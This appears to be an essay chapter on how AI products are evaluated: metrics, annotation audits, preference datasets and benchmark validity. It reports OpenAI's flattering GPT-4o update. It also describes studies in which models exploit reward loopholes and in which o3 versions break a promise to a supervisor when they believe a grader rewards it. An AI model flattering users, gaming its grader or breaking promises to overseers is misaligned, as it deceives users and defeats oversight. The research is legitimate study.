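Companies that build products on top of someone else's model have to choose their own metrics. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who worked on such products, from legal research tools to a creative-writing assistant (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). None of them ran a full set of public benchmarks on their product.

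A data scientist who worked on content moderation chose a measure called F1 because it was the easiest way to have "one number" to show people. It combines precision, the share of flagged comments that really are abusive, with recall, the share of abusive comments that the filter flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two very different filters can have the same F1. In this invented example, people have posted 100 abusive comments.

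| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Abusive comments caught | Harmless comments flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter A | 90% | 60% | 0.72 | 60 | 7 |
| Filter B | 60% | 90% | 0.72 | 90 | 60 |

Some sites would much prefer filter A and others filter B, but a manager who sees only the F1 scores would think it doesn't matter which one the company uses. The data scientist knew precision and recall could be reported separately, but thought this wouldn't help colleagues understand the results.

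Another participant held a meeting about what to measure and found that designers, product managers and engineers were talking about different things. They judged relevance too hard to measure and settled on "groundedness", which is whether a customer's own documents support the chatbot's answer. The product managers understood it, and it was the option people were "rejecting the least".

Groundedness is worth checking because it catches invented facts. But a grounded answer can still be useless, as when someone asks how to cancel a subscription and the chatbot correctly quotes the price from the company's website. Engineers who keep choosing the version with the highest groundedness could end up with a chatbot that quotes documents well but often doesn't answer the question.

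Even then, the team didn't know what to do with the score. When the participant asked what would happen if groundedness were 0.5, the best answer was that they would "monitor for trends". Nobody would say whether a bad score could lead them to withdraw the product. Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble turning test results into improvements, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap.

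Feedback can be too vague to act on. A young Black woman told one team that its chatbot seemed patronizing, and the team believed her but didn't know whether to change the chatbot's instructions, the length of its answers or something else. A precise score can be just as hard to use, because a bad answer might come from the model, the instructions, the search system that finds documents, or some combination of these.

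Some of the examples look more like reluctance than confusion. One participant said that when testers reported problems late in a project, everyone agreed to launch anyway and deal with them later, but nobody did. The team would have needed to agree beforehand that a bad result could delay the launch, since a better explanation of the score wouldn't have helped.

### Testing by feel

Twelve of the 19 participants began with what they called vibe checks, using the model for a while to see whether it seemed right. These checks can be quite careful. The designer of the creative-writing assistant gave the same prompt to several fictional characters, read the answers aloud to hear whether each sounded in character, and recorded scores out of ten in a large spreadsheet.

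Van der Maden and colleagues argue that such checks are necessary for judging language models, and that researchers should help teams improve the checks rather than try to replace them. The best argument for this is that a person can notice a problem nobody thought to list. However, staff don't always see what users see. The team with the patronizing chatbot had seen nothing wrong with it. In another company's trials, when a model did something only loosely related to a request, technical staff would call it a bug, while the person who had made the request was delighted.

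Ordinary users test models by feel too. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical people, and 82% said they had tested models this way. Most tried tasks from their own work and compared models side by side. About 86% had found that a model felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The researchers also studied 40 public comparisons from blogs, videos and forums, and concluded that people personalize both what they ask and how they judge the answer.

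They then tested how much this matters, using coding problems and language models that played different kinds of users. When a simulated beginner compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o, one model won 9% of the time on the original problems and 94% of the time on versions rewritten to suit a beginner. On versions rewritten without the beginner in mind, it won 8% of the time. Real beginners might judge differently from a model that imitates them, but the result makes it plausible that two sensible testers could compare the same two models and reach opposite conclusions.

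### Criteria that change during grading

A team might try to avoid this problem by writing down its criteria before anyone sees an answer. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) describes how nine experienced practitioners tried to set criteria for judging a language model's answers on a simple task. The model had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. The practitioners used a tool that suggested criteria, prompted them to mark answers as good or bad, and built automatic checks to match their marks.

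Their criteria kept changing as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. Sometimes people saw a new kind of bad answer and wanted to add a rule against it. One participant had no view on whether the model should be allowed to take "Nike" from the hashtag #Nike until seeing answers that did. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

People also changed the meaning of their existing rules. Two participants at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model included other items, they accepted answers in which most items were proper nouns. Another participant sometimes gave an answer a bad mark only to be consistent with earlier marks, despite no longer thinking the answer was bad.

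Adding a rule for a newly discovered fault nearly always improves a test, but relaxing a rule is harder to judge, because the original may have been too strict or people may have got used to what the model does. Suppose a test first requires answers to contain only proper nouns, and later accepts answers that contain mostly proper nouns. If 55 of 100 answers meet the first rule and another 30 meet only the second, the pass rate is 55% under the first rule and 85% under the second. A team that marked last month's version by the first rule and this month's by the second would report a large improvement even if the two versions were identical. To compare the versions fairly, it would have to mark the old answers again by the new rule.

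The practitioners had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have settled with more time. According to the paper, this is doubtful because people were adapting their criteria to the answers they saw, and a new model or new instructions would produce different answers. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) accepts the finding and criticizes several other evaluation tools for requiring users to state their criteria at the start. The study shows why a test can be wrong even if the people who wrote it knew the subject well, but with nine people and one small task, it doesn't show how much criteria drift in a real product, where managers and customers also have a say.

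### The decision to launch a flattering ChatGPT

OpenAI's April 2025 update combined many small changes that the company had first tested separately. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

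Testing each change separately could miss this. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference 0.4 points toward the flattering answer. The frank answer still wins by 0.6 points with any one change, but the flattering answer wins by 0.2 with all three.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that OpenAI then made many versions of the update and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from a version called HH, and four employees said that users were also more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had become an important measure for the product team.

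The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off. According to the Times, it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some testers felt the model was "slightly off", but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, where some people were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts might be accurate if the team discussed flattery on Slack but didn't name it in the formal test results. The difference matters because a problem is much easier to investigate when testers name it.

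The metrics were good but the testers had doubts, and OpenAI decided to launch. The release finished on Friday, April 25. Users quickly complained about absurd praise. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

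*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. If it had used the number of people who came back each day, HH would have looked even better.

An A/B test is also poorly suited to finding rare, serious harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. Even if a flattering chatbot made all seven much worse, the average rating would barely change, and some of them might give it a thumbs-up.

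After the rollback, OpenAI said it would start treating problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers. The new rules don't specify how much concern is enough to block a launch or who decides. They also didn't stop the much less serious goblin habit from reaching users later that year.

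The commercial pressure also remained. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the version the company restored was somewhat sycophantic too, but the company didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff about a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### When unease should outweigh the numbers

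The testers were right about this update, but that alone is a poor reason to follow testers' feelings next time. The public heard about the update because it went badly. Cases where testers disliked an update that turned out to be fine rarely get reported, so we don't know how common they are.

A company that always gave its experts the last word would sometimes overrule users who simply wanted something different. People who have spent years shaping a chatbot's tone may dislike any change to it, and their taste can differ from that of the hundreds of millions of people who use it. It is also hard to argue with someone who says only that a model feels wrong. Experts and users disagreed about GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Psychiatrists found it safer than GPT-4o, while some users called it cold and felt they had lost a friend.

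How much weight the numbers deserve depends mostly on whether they could have revealed the problem that worried the testers. If testers think a model has become worse at arithmetic, but it does better on thousands of new arithmetic questions, the company should believe the test. But users tend to like flattery, so OpenAI would have expected a good A/B result from a more flattering model as well as from a better one.

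Suppose one update in ten is badly sycophantic, and that A/B tests come out well for 80% of the sycophantic updates and 60% of the others. A good A/B result then slightly raises the chance that an update is sycophantic, from 10% to 13%. If the testers also complain, how much this should worry the company depends on how often they complain about updates that are fine.

| Testers complain about | Chance of sycophancy after a good A/B test and a complaint |
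| --- | --- |
| 70% of sycophantic updates and 20% of the others | 34% |
| 70% of sycophantic updates and 60% of the others | 15% |

If releasing a sycophantic update is four times as harmful as delaying a good one, the company should delay whenever the chance that the update is sycophantic is above 20%. It should therefore delay because of the first group of testers' doubts but launch despite the second group's. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the testers and the A/B users judge independently. But a company could estimate the real figures by recording its testers' doubts before every launch, including those that went well.

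OpenAI could also have delayed the update for a few days and asked the testers for examples of what felt wrong. Staff could then have given both versions a list of bad business ideas and counted how often each version praised them. Anthropic, a rival company, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own.

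## Checking a project for the points where its goal changed

Someone auditing a finished project usually starts with how often the annotators agreed and how well the model did on its test set. Both figures can be high even if the labeling guidelines contradict the project's purpose, because they measure how well the annotators and the model followed the guidelines.

### Good numbers and the wrong goal

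Suppose the discussion site that wanted fewer members to leave because of abuse has labeled 1,000 comments "toxic" or "not toxic". For 850 of them, the correct label under the guidelines is also the one that fits the site's purpose. For the other 150, it is the opposite one, mostly because the guidelines don't count polite contempt as toxic. Each annotator independently follows the guidelines 95% of the time.

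Two annotators agree when both follow the guidelines or both slip, which happens 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the time (a kappa of 0.81 if half the labels are "toxic"). An annotator's label matches the purpose when the annotator follows the guidelines on one of the 850 comments where the guidelines fit the purpose, or slips on one of the 150 where they don't. This happens 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 81.5% of the time.

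Taking the majority vote of three annotators helps a little. The majority follows the guidelines about 99.3% of the time, so its labels match the purpose on 0.85 × 0.993 + 0.15 × 0.007 ≈ 84.5% of comments. More votes bring the figure closer to 85% but never past it. On the 150 comments where the guidelines conflict with the purpose, a label matches the purpose only when annotators misapply the guidelines, and voting removes most of those mistakes.

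| Measure | Result | Can the team see it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between two annotators | 90.5% | Yes |
| One annotator's match with the purpose | 81.5% | No |
| Match for a majority of three | 84.5% | No |
| Highest match that voting can reach | 85% | No |
| Test score of a model that learned the guidelines perfectly, using majority labels | About 99% | Yes |

The auditor can find the gap by asking the purpose-holder to relabel 100 random comments. The purpose-holder is the person who wanted the system and can say whether it was worth building. Their labels will differ from the majority's on about 15 or 16 comments, and usually on between 8 and 23. If the guidelines were right, the labels would differ on about one comment, and on five or more in only about one audit in a thousand.

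That assumes the purpose-holder never makes a mistake. If they make mistakes on 5% of comments, the expected number of differences is 19 with these guidelines and about 6 with perfect ones. The gap is still clear, but the purpose-holder should recheck the disputed comments before anyone rewrites a rule.

### Six checks

The relabeling measures the size of the gap, and the other checks help find its source. The costs in the table are rough estimates for a project of this size.

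| Check | What it can detect | Cost | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write down the purpose in its holder's words | People working toward different goals | An hour or two | Aims the person has forgotten or won't admit |
| List each restatement and what it dropped | The step where the goal changed, and who changed it | Several days | Changes that nobody recorded or remembers |
| Collect annotators' questions and the answers | Gaps in the guidelines, and answers that contradict the purpose | A day or two, if the messages survive | Questions that nobody asked |
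| Have the purpose-holder relabel a sample | How often the labels miss the purpose | A few hours of a senior person's time | Rare problems, and errors the purpose-holder shares |
| Compare hurried with unhurried labels | Judgments that change under time pressure | Payment for a few hundred extra labels | Faults in the guidelines, which extra time doesn't fix |
| List the signals that a release decision overruled | Warnings the team had before launch | A day or two | Warnings that nobody wrote down |

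### Following the purpose from step to step

The auditor should interview the purpose-holder before showing them any guidelines or scores, since people easily adopt the wording of a document in front of them. The auditor can usefully ask what result would disappoint them even if the model scored well. An executive at the discussion site might say they would be disappointed if good members still left. If two executives give different answers, the auditor should write down both, because the team may have been serving only one of them.

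The next job is to find each later version of the goal in emails, meeting notes, guidelines and test plans. Dated documents are better than memories, which tend to make the path look more deliberate than it was. For the discussion site, the record could look like this:

| Version of the goal | What it dropped |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer members leave because of abuse | Nothing: this is the purpose |
| Predict whether a comment is toxic | Abuse that builds up over several comments |
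| Insults and threats count; swearing alone does not | Polite contempt |
| Get as many fresh comments right as possible | Which mistakes drive members away |
| Beat the old filter | Whether either filter is good enough |

Each change on the list makes the goal easier to work with, and some of the resulting losses may be acceptable. The auditor needs to know who accepted each loss and whether the person whose purpose the project serves was told about it. At CarCorp, such a list would have shown how the goal of keeping car dealers as customers became a cutoff on borrowers' credit scores.

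Checking is much easier if the project kept records along the way. In *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) spent two and a half years studying what those records should contain, using 33 interviews and five workshops with the Buenos Aires and Sofia companies that Miceli had visited in 2019. By then, the Sofia company was sending most of its projects to annotators in Syria.

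Managers at both companies had designed the first versions. In Buenos Aires, Nati, who had worked on the gas-station trial, led a redesign that gave each project a wiki. The Sofia company drafted a form for the scope of the work, a form describing the dataset, and a post-mortem form for the end of the project. Its founder, Eva, also wanted written proof of what a client had asked for, in case the client later added requirements. But the forms were in English, which most of the Syrian annotators didn't speak.

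In one workshop, three researchers from a Nordic university played annotators. They were the clients for a system that would monitor a harbor on thermal video and raise an alarm if someone fell into the water. They expected annotators to ask about categories, edge cases and how precise the labels had to be. The real annotators also wanted to know what the work paid, and whether the data could harm the people in it or the people looking at it.

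Workers at both companies asked for a description of the product their labels would train, and for a log with the date, time and author of every update to the rules. An auditor could use that log to tell which labels followed which version of a rule. A post-mortem would add the edge cases the team learned about too late to put in the guidelines.

Keeping such records takes a lot of work. Pablo, a team leader in Buenos Aires, said his team had gone from documenting nothing to "documenting everything". Gathering the information for an update often took weeks. Some workers didn't know they could look at other projects' wikis, and managers restricted access because clients wanted confidentiality. Another team leader, Sole, wondered who she was writing for, because the company had begun to think mainly about what clients wanted to see.

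The wikis and the scope-of-work form were in use, so companies can evidently keep records of this kind. The versions the workers designed are still proposals, and Miceli and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the documents improved the labels. The workers may also have been more cautious in their suggestions than they wanted to be, because the Buenos Aires company declined to hold a session without managers.

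Other templates are meant mainly for the people who commission or publish a dataset. *CrowdWorkSheets* proposes questions about decisions such as how to formulate the task and whom to choose as annotators. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) revised a similar toolkit in *Data Statements*, partly by comparing it with another, datasheets. *The Problems with Proxies* argues that the people who labeled the data are best placed to supply many of these details, but clients rarely ask them. An auditor should therefore treat a form that only the client filled in as the client's account of the project.

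### What annotators asked, and what they didn't

Annotators' questions may be scattered across chats, emails and reviewers' corrections. The auditor can sort them by the rule they concern, then ask the purpose-holder to answer the ten most common without seeing the answers annotators got. Where the answers differ, the auditor can examine the rule in question.

If annotators ask few questions, that is weak evidence that the guidelines are clear, since the annotators in Sofia who sorted faces into seven ethnicities apparently asked none. To find out what each annotator understands by a word such as "helpful", Ghafouri and colleagues recommend cognitive interviews, a survey research method in which people answer a question and explain how they understood it and why they chose their answer.

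In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) used 30-minute interviews of this kind to choose annotators to recognize qualities such as curiosity, compassion and moral outrage in comments from news sites. The annotators discussed examples in three training sessions, and the researchers revised the definitions of these qualities in response. After that the definitions stayed fixed, but the annotators met a researcher every week to talk about difficult comments.

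Annotators were still finding new problems in the definitions weeks after they started. One advised the researchers, "Don't finalize the attribute categories and definitions till after the training week." An auditor will probably learn more from annotators who have done the job for a month than from people trying it for the first time.

Agreement was higher than in an earlier dataset of similar size, which crowdworkers had labeled without such discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement, was 0.25 higher on average. For curiosity it was 0.63, compared with 0.19 in the earlier dataset, and for constructive comments it was 0.44, compared with 0.31. The comparison can't show how much the interviews or meetings contributed, because the annotators, their training and their working conditions also differed.

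Schmer-Galunder and colleagues also point out that alpha doesn't measure label quality. Researchers have therefore tested how this method affects agreement, but not whether it brings labels closer to what a client wants.

The full method is expensive. Each annotator earns $2,550 in base pay for working 17 hours a week for ten weeks at $15 an hour, and a skilled researcher has to run the meetings. An audit takes much less work. Ten half-hour interviews take five hours, plus the time to prepare and compare them.

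### Relabeling without the guidelines

The purpose-holder should judge each comment without seeing the guidelines or the existing labels, using a question close to the purpose, such as "Would we lose good members if people kept writing this?" Someone who knows the guidelines well then slowly applies them to every comment that the purpose-holder and the annotator labeled differently. If this person reaches the annotator's label, the guidelines are at fault, but if they reach the purpose-holder's label, the annotator probably made a mistake.

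In the example, one annotator would label 18 or 19 of 100 comments differently from the purpose-holder. The guidelines would cause about 14 of these differences, and slips would cause about four. More training could prevent the slips, but it would make the annotator more likely to mislabel the comments that the guidelines get wrong.

Some clients already label a few items themselves to test workers. *The Problems with Proxies*, which draws on interviews with 52 people who commission work on crowdsourcing platforms, reports that some clients compared workers' answers with their own, while others compared them with the most common answer. In both cases, a mismatch counts against the worker. Clients could use the same comparison to test their guidelines, but they would have to consider that a worker whose answer differs might have followed the guidelines correctly.

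Checking annotators against the majority answer can remove the best one. Suppose one annotator ignores the site's guidelines and labels every comment as the purpose requires. That person would match the majority of three others on 84.5% of comments, while an ordinary annotator would match it on about 94%. A rule that drops anyone below 90% would therefore remove the only annotator whose labels were all correct.

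The paper suggests that clients publish the criteria they use to judge workers, let workers help design those criteria, and allow appeals. It presents these as proposals for further study. Appeals might be especially useful to an auditor, because a worker who contests a rejection has to explain which rule seemed wrong.

A sample of 100 comments can easily miss rare problems. The auditor can add comments from groups that seem risky, such as those that prompted the most questions, but should count them separately so they don't distort the overall estimate.

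The person who holds the project's purpose can also be wrong about what serves it. An executive who compares chatbot answers may prefer the flattering one, just as users did. The discussion site can avoid this problem by looking up which members left and what other members had written to them. An auditor should use outcomes like these wherever they exist.

### Hurried labels and overruled warnings

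Time limits are worth checking separately because clients often set them with little evidence. Among the clients in *The Problems with Proxies* who explained how they estimated how long a task would take, 12 made a rough guess, nine asked colleagues to try it, and only three ran a formal pilot with workers. One client rejected work that took far less time than its own team had needed. This may catch cheats, but it also penalizes workers who have become fast by drawing thousands of boxes.

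Hurried annotators may stop consulting the guidelines. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports that annotators kept going back to their written rules, especially at first, and found this slow and tedious. Its solution is a tool that turns the rules into yes-or-no questions and shows them one at a time. This should make the rules easier to follow, but that helps only if the rules are correct.

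To measure the effect of hurry, the auditor can randomly split annotators into two groups that label the same 200 comments, one with the usual time limit and one without, and make sure that nobody in the second group loses pay for being slow. The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose half the comments are toxic and 12 labels change when the limit is removed. If six change each way, the limit was probably causing ordinary slips. If 11 change from "not toxic" to "toxic", hurried annotators were missing abuse.

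For the release decision, the auditor lists every bad test result, complaint and expert doubt that the team knew about before launch. For each one, the auditor records who overruled it, the reason they gave at the time, and what evidence would have changed their mind. Even vague remarks belong on the list, such as the comment by OpenAI's testers that the flattering ChatGPT felt "slightly off". If the team can't name any result that would have stopped the launch, its tests probably had little influence on the decision.

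The auditor should make the same list for a few launches that went well, for comparison. These lists and the comparison of hurried with unhurried labels are also proposals, though they use ordinary methods.

### Finding out what a preference dataset rewards

The purpose-holder can't read 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and the annotators may have had no definition of a better answer. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, offer a way to work backward from the choices to what they reward:

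1. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives a description of how the two differ.
2. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder breaks these differences down into 32 features. On average, about four of them apply to any one pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". Another model tests the phrase on 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop features whose descriptions don't fit.
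4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when both answers are the same length.

They applied this to seven datasets. LMArena, one of those in the table, collects votes from users who compare chatbots' answers.

| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in its chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 points |
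| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |

A developer who mixed LMArena's votes with HH-RLHF's rankings would reward refusals of harmful requests in one dataset and penalize them in the other. Annotators who marked down expressions of uncertainty may have wanted a direct answer only where one was possible, but a model trained on their preferences could learn never to admit doubt.

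The phrases can mislead anyone who doesn't read the examples behind them. When Movva and colleagues looked at the answers behind the Community Alignment result, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked. The phrase alone makes the annotators look hostile to environmentalism, yet 75% of them described themselves as center or left-leaning. A model trained on their choices might still avoid sustainability when it is relevant.

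The first three steps don't require annotators' choices, so an auditor can use them before anyone pays for labels. If both answers in every pair are equally cautious, annotators can't express a preference about caution. The answers in the PRISM dataset came from 21 models but differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with "diverse values", and those answers differed more in content.

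The researchers also tried a repair. They trained a small reward model on LMArena's votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. The model got 8.9% right, while guessing would have scored 25%. They then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss in other areas such as mathematics and following instructions.

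This is the strongest test of any remedy here, because it compares models trained with and without the change. Even with the change, the reward model is still wrong on more than half of the safety questions, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot with it. They also had to decide that the voters were wrong, a decision that in a company would belong to the purpose-holder.

The features leave out a good deal of what influences people's choices. They predicted those choices with an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model that reads the full text. In a sample of choices that annotators had explained in their own words, at least one applicable feature matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for features picked at random. The researchers excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so an auditor can't use the method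 to check whether raters were rewarding wrong answers to those. The method also uses only 32 features for a whole dataset, so it could miss a rare habit like ChatGPT's goblins.

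## What fieldwork shows that benchmarks miss, and what it cannot show

Movva and colleagues worked out what seven preference datasets reward without visiting an annotation office. If software can do that, it is fair to ask why anyone should spend months watching people label pictures. The argument for fieldwork (observing people at work, joining in or interviewing them) runs roughly like this:

1. Benchmark research usually takes an objective as given and tests how a model pursues it.
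2. Many distortions happen before the objective exists.
3. So benchmark research can't see those distortions, and someone has to study the people who set the objective.

### Starting from a finished objective

Some alignment researchers understandably take their measures as given. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about 30 minutes, and worked to improve the model's scores on public benchmarks for safety. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

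Chen and colleagues see it as an advantage that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, but fallible humans wrote the benchmarks. The researchers also tried the best methods on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models. These checks should expose a method that only suits one test. They wouldn't expose a mistake common to all the tests, for instance if they all counted open praise as sycophancy and ignored quiet agreement.

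Experiments on faulty rewards usually start with a fault that the researchers chose. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games built with loopholes, such as a proxy metric or a chance to tamper with the reward, which models often learned to exploit. This is a good way to study what models do with a loophole, but it can't explain how loopholes get into real training, because the researchers created these loopholes themselves.

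In *Harder than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) made a rough count of how many of 522 prominent benchmarks include conditions that people meet in organizations, such as scattered information or unclear authority. The developers of only 118 (23%) claimed to include any. In one of the paper's examples, two companies have merged and an employee has to work out the date from which some colleagues' service counts. The calculation is trivial, but the handbook, the merger agreement and the former employees may give different dates. A typical benchmark would give the model the relevant facts and a clear question.

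Two of the four authors work for Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers and might gain if developers wanted more elaborate tests. The count also supports the argument only indirectly, because a benchmark can include awkward colleagues and still have a fixed goal.

There is less doubt that distortions can happen before an objective exists. CarCorp replaced the goal of loyal car dealers with a credit-score cutoff before anyone had a model worth testing, and the client in Sofia chose its seven ethnicity categories before annotators saw any faces. Other distortions arise later, as when OpenAI reused answers full of references to goblins as training examples. Nobody has a random sample of projects, so we can't say how many distortions arise early more precisely than "many".

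### What a dataset doesn't record

Four kinds of information tend to disappear before outsiders receive a dataset or a model.

- **Rejected alternatives.** CarCorp's data scientists wanted the company to collect dealers' decisions. An outsider with only the final data would see credit-score ranges, and might suggest a better algorithm.
- **Reasons.** One product team chose groundedness as its metric because it was the option colleagues objected to least. Someone who saw only the metric might assume that the team thought it mattered most.
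- **Unwritten rules.** When Teju's colleague told her to skip an ambiguous product, the dataset lost a row, and nothing in the remaining rows showed why.
- **Overruled warnings.** OpenAI's testers felt that the flattering update was off. The A/B results contained no sign of this.

The reason a team uses a poor metric affects what it should do next. Suggesting a better one may be enough if nobody had thought of it, but the suggestion will probably fail again if a manager already rejected that metric because it would delay a launch.

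Some of this can be learned without an observer. The public learned about OpenAI's testers from the company's own account and from journalists' interviews, and a well-kept decision log would include rejected alternatives. Observation matters most for unwritten rules, which people seldom mention in interviews, especially when admitting to them could bring criticism.

### Finding a bad measure from scores alone

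Benchmark research can detect some early distortions. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found evidence of mislabeled benchmarks without interviewing anyone. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for some aspect of safety. Then they grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the other.

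They excluded four benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems, which left 48. Capability benchmarks for the same concept mostly agreed, although a reasoning benchmark often agreed as closely with a knowledge benchmark as with another reasoning benchmark. Safety benchmarks agreed much less. For bias, refusal and unsafe-content detection, the correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was often near zero or negative.

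A test's format predicted its rankings better than the concept it measured did. In a regression that included both, sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). When the researchers classified format only by whether a language model was the judge, the effect of sharing a concept disappeared. Two safety tests can therefore agree because they use the same kind of judge.

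BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure bias, can also reflect how well a model reasons. One of its questions states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. A developer could improve a model's reasoning, see its BBQ score rise, and announce progress on bias that hadn't happened. This is a real risk because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

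Low agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad. "Safety" covers many things, and Desai and colleagues point out that two tests can reasonably define the same concept differently. Their analysis doesn't remove the effect of general ability, which may raise a model's scores on everything. But the method did detect a difference that test developers had intended, because models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of whether they also refuse harmless ones.

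Quantitative research can detect misspecification if it has a second measure to compare with the first. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because they had records of patients' illnesses as well as the cost of their care. A single measure, or several that share a fault, would not have revealed the problem. Comparing measures also doesn't explain why people choose one over another. BBQ has a separate bias score, yet companies more often report accuracy. They might do so out of habit, because accuracy is easier to explain, or because it looks better, and running more models would not show which.

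### Whether a model follows its grader

Other experiments reveal things about models that fieldwork could not. Suppose one model has learned to do what its developers intend, and another has learned to do whatever its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards. The two models act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Watching the developers at work wouldn't help to tell them apart either.

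Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two tendencies. They call the second one reward-seeking. It is easy to confuse with reward hacking, and Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, explains the difference with examples. A game-playing program that spins a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of reward. A coding model that decides not to rig a test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

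The experiment works as follows:

1. The researchers produce fake articles, papers and textbook passages in which the grader rewards one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. They train one copy of a model on these documents. A second copy gets documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same task, and the researchers measure how far the behavior shifts toward whatever the grader supposedly rewards.

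The second copy is needed because reading about a behavior can make a model do it more often, regardless of who is said to like it. Both copies read about both behaviors, so this effect should largely cancel out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, also describes a check on the method. The researchers trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model shifted most toward the authority it had been trained to please.

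They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training, before any safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise when it has learned that the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it when it has learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
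| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The right-hand column is alarming for anyone who relies on tests. A company that ran only the condition it reports would see promise-breaking fall from 24% to 9% and conclude that training had made the model more honest.

The results come from one training run, and from model versions that users never received. On neutral choices, such as which of two coding styles to use, the shift toward the grader also grew on average over the run, but by different amounts in different tests. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the same effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect, though it doesn't refute the original result, because Olmo's training differs from o3's.

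### Why a habit spreads

Van der Weij and colleagues have since tried to explain why some traits become more common during training. Their framework, set out in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), divides the change in a trait into measurable training pressures. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* had proposed a similar link between variety and reward-seeking, using a toy mathematical model.

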